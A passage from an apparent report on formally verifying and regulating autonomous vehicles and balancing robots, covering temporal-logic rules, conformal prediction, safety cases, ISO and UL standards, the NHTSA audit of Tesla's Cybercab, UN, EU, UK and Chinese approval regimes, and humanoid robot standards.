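| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 2 m/s (jog) | 0 | 3 m/s |
| 3 m/s (run) | 0 | 1 m/s |

People on a narrow pavement often stand a metre from passing cars. If the proof assumes they could move into the road at jogging speed, the car has to wait until they leave. If it assumes they move no faster than a slow walk, the car can pass at 3 m/s, but the proof no longer applies when a child runs out.

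Oncoming traffic causes the same difficulty at higher speed. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² could cross a 3.5-metre lane in 1.3 seconds, and in that time two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s each close a gap of 40 metres. A proof that allowed for such a swerve would rule out driving on most two-lane roads. Engineers therefore have to assume that oncoming drivers keep to their lane, although a driver who falls asleep may not.

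Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case verification can restrict a system too much even if real behaviour is mostly harmless. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids some of these restrictions by proving only that, if its assumptions about other drivers hold, the car won't cause a crash.

### Rules that are hard to write down

"Does not collide" is easy to formalize because it compares a distance with zero. A rule about school buses needs more care. A first attempt in temporal logic might be:

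□( signals on ⇒ (¬pass U signals off) )

Here □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". Whenever the bus's signals are on, the car must not pass until they are off.

This formula contains a mistake, because the standard definition of "until", which Manganaris and colleagues give, also requires the second condition to eventually come true. If a bus broke down and its lights never stopped flashing, the car would violate the formula even if it waited forever. The formula also lacks exceptions, such as the one in most US states for oncoming drivers on the other side of a median. Even a correct formula wouldn't have prevented the Waymo school bus incidents in which the system failed to recognise the signals.

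Yielding reasonably is even harder to express as a formula, because a formula needs a threshold and there is no agreed one between a considerate gap and a rude one. Engineers can choose three seconds and prove that the car always leaves that much, but whether three seconds is reasonable is still a judgement. Rules can also conflict. If a lorry is unloading in the lane, a car may have to cross a solid line or block the traffic behind it.

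*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) reports that Rizaldi and colleagues formalized some traffic rules in Isabelle, a proof assistant, using simplified models of roads and vehicles, and generated monitoring programs from the formalized rules. Such a program can check whether a car obeyed the written rules, but somebody still has to decide what the rules mean. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes research on software agents that could resolve ambiguous rules and competing goals in traffic.

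### Conformal prediction as a statistical substitute

Engineers who can't justify a firm limit on an error can calculate one from data, with a stated chance of being wrong. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the method. Engineers record K errors, sort them from smallest to largest and choose a failure probability δ. The limit C is the p-th smallest error, where

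p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The next error is then no larger than C with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose engineers record a car's largest error in measuring the distance to pedestrians on each of 19 drives. With δ = 10%, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest of the 19 errors are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 metres, the 18th smallest is 0.8 metres. A planner that leaves an extra 0.8 metres around pedestrians therefore has at least a 90% chance of allowing for every such error on a new drive.

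This works because the new drive's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It exceeds 0.8 metres only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

Conformal prediction needs enough data. If p is larger than K, the method gives no finite limit. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 10% takes at least 9 recordings, 1% takes 99, and one in a million takes 999,999. The method can't replace the long test campaigns needed for rare failures. In one study that Mitra and colleagues describe, it guaranteed 75% safety for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar, which is far too low for a public road.

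The percentage also applies only to the unit that engineers recorded, which in the example is a whole drive. If they had recorded errors in single camera frames, the 90% would apply to a single frame, and a drive contains thousands of frames. The percentage is also an average over all conditions. If one drive in ten takes place at night, the limit could fail on every night drive and still hold on 90% of all drives.

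The guarantee fails when conditions change, because the new drive is no longer interchangeable with the recorded ones. Suppose all 19 recorded drives took place in daylight and errors double at night. The 0.8-metre limit then covers only night drives on which the daytime error would have been 0.4 metres or less. If half of night drives meet that condition, coverage at night drops from 90% to 50%, and the calculation does not reveal the drop. Using the limit can also change the conditions, because a planner that keeps more distance makes the car measure pedestrians from farther away, where its errors may be larger.

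### After retraining

A verifier calculates its limits from a network's weights. Retraining changes those weights, so a proof about the old network doesn't cover the new one, even if both drive alike in every test. Mitra and colleagues list how to transfer proofs between versions as an open question for systems that use cameras, with only preliminary work on simpler systems.

For now, engineers have to repeat the calculation for every release. This is quick for small networks. Ghalan and colleagues computed each of their bounds in a few minutes on one graphics processor. For larger networks, the calculation may not finish.

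Proofs about other parts of the system remain valid when the network is replaced. The gap rule that Prebet and colleagues proved for highway driving doesn't depend on any network, so engineers would only have to check the new network's choices against it. Lützow's brake team also proved that separately tested models of a system's parts can be combined into a model that conforms to the whole system. If a car has five parts with four versions each, engineers can test 20 models instead of 1,024 combinations.

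But a new controller may use the machine in ways the old recordings don't cover. When the brake team doubled one setting in the pressure controller, the pressure during part of the next stop rose faster than their old model allowed. They widened the model's ranges to include the new run, but one run is too few for a statistical guarantee. A retrained driving network that brakes later and harder could also invalidate a brake model, even though nobody has changed the brakes.

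### False assumptions and monitored ones

One view is that a proof based on false assumptions is worse than no proof, because people may trust it and test less. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on grasping space debris in which requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

The opposing view is that every safety argument has assumptions, and a proof at least states them. Relying on a good driving record also means assuming that future roads will resemble past ones, but the record doesn't list the conditions to check. If the assumptions are stated, engineers can monitor them while the machine runs and slow or stop it when one fails.

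Ishii's experiment on the path-following controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system, supports this view. The controller is hand-written rather than learned. Ishii proved that a simplified model of the car stays near its planned path and can reach the next target point. Ishii then ran the real software in two simulators and used a program to check the recordings for violations of the proof's assumptions. The tolerance was 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

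| Share of short stretches of driving | Simple simulator | More detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions held, car reached the target | 84% | 77% |
| All assumptions held, car missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Car did not start in an allowed state | 9% | 11% |
| A later assumption failed | 7% | 12% |

The car never missed the target while the assumptions held. When a later assumption failed, the car usually missed, so the monitor's warnings were informative. But the proof didn't cover a sixth to a quarter of the stretches. The table also leaves out 7 and 19 of the 163 planned drives, which failed without producing a recording. Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, though the program is fast enough to run during a drive.

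Monitoring works best for quantities the machine can measure, such as its own speed and acceleration. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that uses such quantities to predict whether a car is about to leave its operational design domain. A perception contract is harder to monitor, because the car would need the true distance to know that its estimate is wrong. Grip is also hard to monitor, because a car on an icy road may be able to measure it only by braking, when it is too late to stop.

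## What standards and regulators accept as evidence of safety

No single method shows that a whole robotaxi is safe. A company may prove that the vehicle keeps a safe following distance, test its brakes on a bench, and estimate its average crash rate from miles driven on the road. Companies combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The United Nations' new rules on automated driving and China's new mandatory standard both rely on safety cases.

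### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night on mapped city streets at up to 25 mph. The company breaks this into smaller claims that it can test or calculate:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at least 30 metres ahead | 3,000 recorded night-time encounters without a miss |
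| It can stop within 16 metres | A calculation with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², plus brake tests on dry and wet roads |
| It stops if a sensor fails or gets dirty | Tests in which engineers cover or disconnect sensors |
| The company will notice if one of these claims stops being true | A plan for reviewing near misses and hard braking after launch |

The argument is the reasoning that links the smaller claims to the main one. In this example, a car that detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and needs 16 metres to stop has 14 metres to spare.

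An assessor then looks for gaps, and this fragment has at least two. It lacks a claim that the planning software will brake for a detected pedestrian, which a learned planner might not do. The detection evidence is also weak. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss put the miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the fleet encounters 10,000 pedestrians a night, up to ten misses a night would be consistent with that result.

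If the company argues that lidar detects the people its cameras miss, it needs evidence of how often both sensors miss the same person. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, so the true rate may be higher.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by assuming that its vehicles are safe because they have a good crash record.

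### What the road standards require of a learned component

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems, deals with harm from malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The most serious hazards get level D, where the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. An example of such a failure is a memory error that changes one of a network's weights.

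The standard's software requirements fit neural networks poorly. Engineers are supposed to specify what each unit of code does, review the code and measure how much of it their tests execute. But a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions whether the camera shows a pedestrian or an empty road, so one test can execute all of its code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

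ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has malfunctioned. In low sun, a camera and a network may both work as designed and still miss a cyclist. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They fix the known hazards or keep the car away from them, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo's school bus problem belongs in this category because no component had broken.

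ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.) It covers a learned component's data, training, testing and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the specification defines nine properties for data: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence matters because a network may do well on test images from the same drives as its training images and then fail on a new street.

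UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets requirements for the safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and it requires independent assessment. The company must also choose measurements that would show after launch if a claim in the case was wrong. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a technology.

None of the four standards requires a formal proof of a neural network. ISO 26262 comes closest by recommending formal verification of software units at its two highest safety integrity levels, but engineers may use other methods. A company can still include a proof in its safety case. For example, the proof of the gap rule for highway driving would be good evidence for a claim about following distance. A general requirement for proof would be impossible to meet for perception networks, because there is no exact specification of correct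 perception to prove them against.

### Self-certification in the United States and the Cybercab audit

American law doesn't require regulators to approve a car model before it is sold. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA sets performance requirements, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency can investigate afterwards. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles.

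The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection. None of them tests automated driving as a whole, so a car could meet every standard and still be driven by a network that runs red lights. States can address part of this gap by restricting access to their roads, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

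Standards written for cars with drivers can be legally unclear when applied to driverless cars. A rule on brake pedals could mean that every car needs one, or only that a pedal must meet certain requirements if the car has one. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs. The agency has since begun eight rulemakings, including ones on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until those rulemakings are finished.

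Tesla had to give NHTSA sworn answers about its Cybercab by 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions but the public version contains no information, so outsiders can't assess the company's reasoning. Even a favourable result would mainly show that the car meets equipment standards, not that its network drives safely.

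NHTSA is considering broader guidance, which would not bind companies. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on the guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments are due by July 2027. A binding rule might face a legal obstacle. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, whereas a safety case leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

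The American approach therefore depends heavily on what NHTSA learns after launch. The agency has asked to keep collecting crash reports for another three years, with simpler requirements that focus on safety-critical information. Simpler reports cost companies less, but they may leave out details that would help investigators find patterns.

### Approval before sale

Other major markets require an authority's agreement before a company can sell or deploy an automated car:

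| Regime | What happens before launch | Level of safety required | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | No unreasonable risk | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority approves the vehicle type, and other participating countries recognise the approval | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
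| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle and a company that answers for its driving | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in 2024, full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Assessors examine the safety case and test the vehicle | At least that of a qualified, attentive driver | Mandatory for new types from July 2027 and for all types from July 2028 |

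The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires more than tests because the systems are so complex. Manufacturers must also submit documents showing that the systems pose no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios throughout their lifetime.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. Each country decides whether to incorporate it into national law. The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Neither the United States nor China has joined the 1958 agreement.

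The main duties of manufacturers under the new global rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), include having an audited safety management system and showing that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. Their cars must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how the cars perform. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these processes and on the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

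The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This resembles a safety property, but it doesn't specify the starting states or disturbances that a proof would need. Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements and doesn't mandate any particular technology. A company can therefore meet the requirement with an argument that convinces the authority.

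Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls the comparison with a competent and careful driver a central principle. This comparison is hard to make because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers alone.

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, made the idea measurable for single manoeuvres. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s more slowly. Ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force, the model driver needs

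10 × 1.15 + 10²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 18 metres

to avoid a collision. An automated car that crashes after a cut-in at 25 metres has done worse than the model driver, but one that crashes after a cut-in at 10 metres may not have. No similar formula exists for reading a police officer's gestures.

Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments should follow, with final drafts due by January 2029.

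In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The criminal penalty addresses a weakness of any safety case, which is that the company knows far more about the system than the assessor does.

China based its standard on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulations, track tests and road tests. Cars must be able to bring themselves to a minimal-risk state, and those that rely on a human to take over must monitor whether that person can do so. According to IGARR's *China* (2026), assessors check the safety case as well as testing the vehicle. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, as SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains,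 and cars must comply with it to be sold.

These regimes don't yet share a detailed method for judging AI. A UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Why machine rules assume that switching off is safe

Most industrial machines, such as saws and conveyors, are less dangerous without power because they stop moving. Machine-safety standards therefore require an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to cut it after bringing the machine to a controlled halt. European machinery law also requires machines to cut the energy supply to their moving parts once they have stopped. It allows an exception if a machine needs power for operational reasons and a control system monitors whether it stays still.

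A standing biped needs that exception because it falls when its motors lose power. But monitoring only detects that the robot has started to move and doesn't keep it upright.

The existing robot standards also don't fully cover actively balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

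Manufacturers of industrial robots commonly have to show that the hardware behind a safety function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If regulators applied this limit to falls by a learned balance controller, the 3/n rule would require three million hours of testing without a fall. Agility's robots had logged about 65,000 hours by autumn 2026. Repeating such a test for each software release is unrealistic, so a standard has to allow other evidence or require that people be kept out of the robot's reach.

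### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to close part of the gap. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing the standard, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation, and a wider vote and final text were yet to come.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies to robots with legs or wheels, but only in places that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. It would therefore not have applied to the robots that kicked children at a science museum and a martial arts show. A revised standard for service robots,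 ISO 13482, was awaiting final approval in June.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess those in which machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is unclear whether this includes a walking policy, because its weights may stay fixed after sale and the manufacturer may argue that walking is not a safety function. A learned detector that makes a robot kneel when someone approaches more clearly performs a safety function, but its weights may also be fixed.

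DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version of ISO 25785-1. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognized European standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The ISO text was still a committee draft in June, so the European version is unlikely to be ready when the regulation takes effect. Until it is ready, each manufacturer has to make its own case that a balancing robot is safe.

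Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from August to produce at least 100 key standards by 2028. They would cover testing, interfaces, identification codes, ethics and safety, and more than 200 companies would promote and apply them. The plan does not set a required level of safety.

China's first six national standards for humanoids show what such documents can contain. They take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of their figures:

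- an advised top speed of 0.5 m/s near people
- at least 200 updates a second of the robot's estimate of its own state
- no more than 20 milliseconds to calculate each whole-body movement
- a stable walking speed of at least 1 m/s on flat ground without a load
- a success rate of at least 90% when gripping rigid objects with one arm

E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, said the figures were minimum requirements. The figures make products easier to compare, and one of the six standards describes a common simulator for testing robots. But none of the reported figures limits how often a robot may fall.

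The speed limit reduces the danger from walking collisions much more than the danger from falls. A 35 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s has about 4 joules of energy from its forward motion, but it can release roughly 240 joules by toppling over. Walking slowly helps the robot stop in a single short step, but it doesn't soften the impact if the robot falls on someone.

### Proof before deployment, or monitoring afterwards

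No tool can prove that a complete driving network is safe, so the practical dispute is over how much other evidence companies should need before exposing the public to their machines.

The best argument for early, gradual deployment is that waiting also leads to deaths. In most of the scenarios that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled in 2017, allowing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The result depends on people adopting the cars and on the cars improving with use.

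Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Only large-scale driving could have produced this evidence. The fleet drives 15 million miles a month, so if it stopped for six months and human drivers covered those miles, there would be about 18 more such crashes.

Flexible rules also have support from AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, which backed the UN draft's focus on performance rather than detailed requirements. A detailed rule could tie companies to a design that soon becomes outdated.

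Critics can reply that Waymo's record is known only in hindsight and belongs to one company. A rule also has to protect people from the least careful developer, whose cars may drive worse than humans do. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a lower average death rate isn't enough. A fleet could reduce deaths overall and still put pedestrians, who have not agreed to take part in a trial, at greater risk.

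Recalls also come after faulty cars are already on the road. Avride had 16 crashes on record before federal investigators opened a case, and Waymo's cars drove roughly 17 million miles with the school bus fault before the first fix was complete.

Regulators could get stronger evidence before launch without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They could require a directed search for failures and proofs for small components such as a braking filter, and have outsiders repeat the work. Verifiers and directed searches have already found faults in a neural network for highway driving and a walking policy that had passed ordinary simulated tests.

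Such checks would miss any hazard outside the model. They would also provide little evidence about how customers use a car that sometimes needs a human driver. The FIA, the international motoring federation, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a system can be technically capable without ordinary drivers knowing how to operate it safely.

How quickly a fleet grows matters as much as when it starts, because starting small limits the harm from an unsafe system. Suppose a new robotaxi has twice as many crashes involving serious injury or death per mile as human drivers do, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 cars would then cause about one extra serious crash a year, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would cause more than 100.

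A small fleet can also reveal some problems early. Over the 5 million miles that 100 cars cover in a year, human drivers would have about 19 crashes with a reported injury. If the robotaxis had 38, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But human drivers would have only about one serious crash over that distance, so two by the robotaxis could easily be due to chance. A regulator could use the number of injury crashes to decide whether a fleet may grow, but would still need simulation, directed searches and engineering arguments to assess the risk of rarer, serious crashes.

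The UN rules require both a safety case before approval and monitoring afterwards. It is not yet known whether this catches more faults than the American system, because Regulation 185 has not taken effect.

The case for monitoring and recall is weaker for walking robots because there is much less to monitor, and NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover them. But robot companies can run their machines for thousands of hours behind barriers in real warehouses, count every fall, and remove the barriers only once they have the results, an option robotaxi companies mostly lack.
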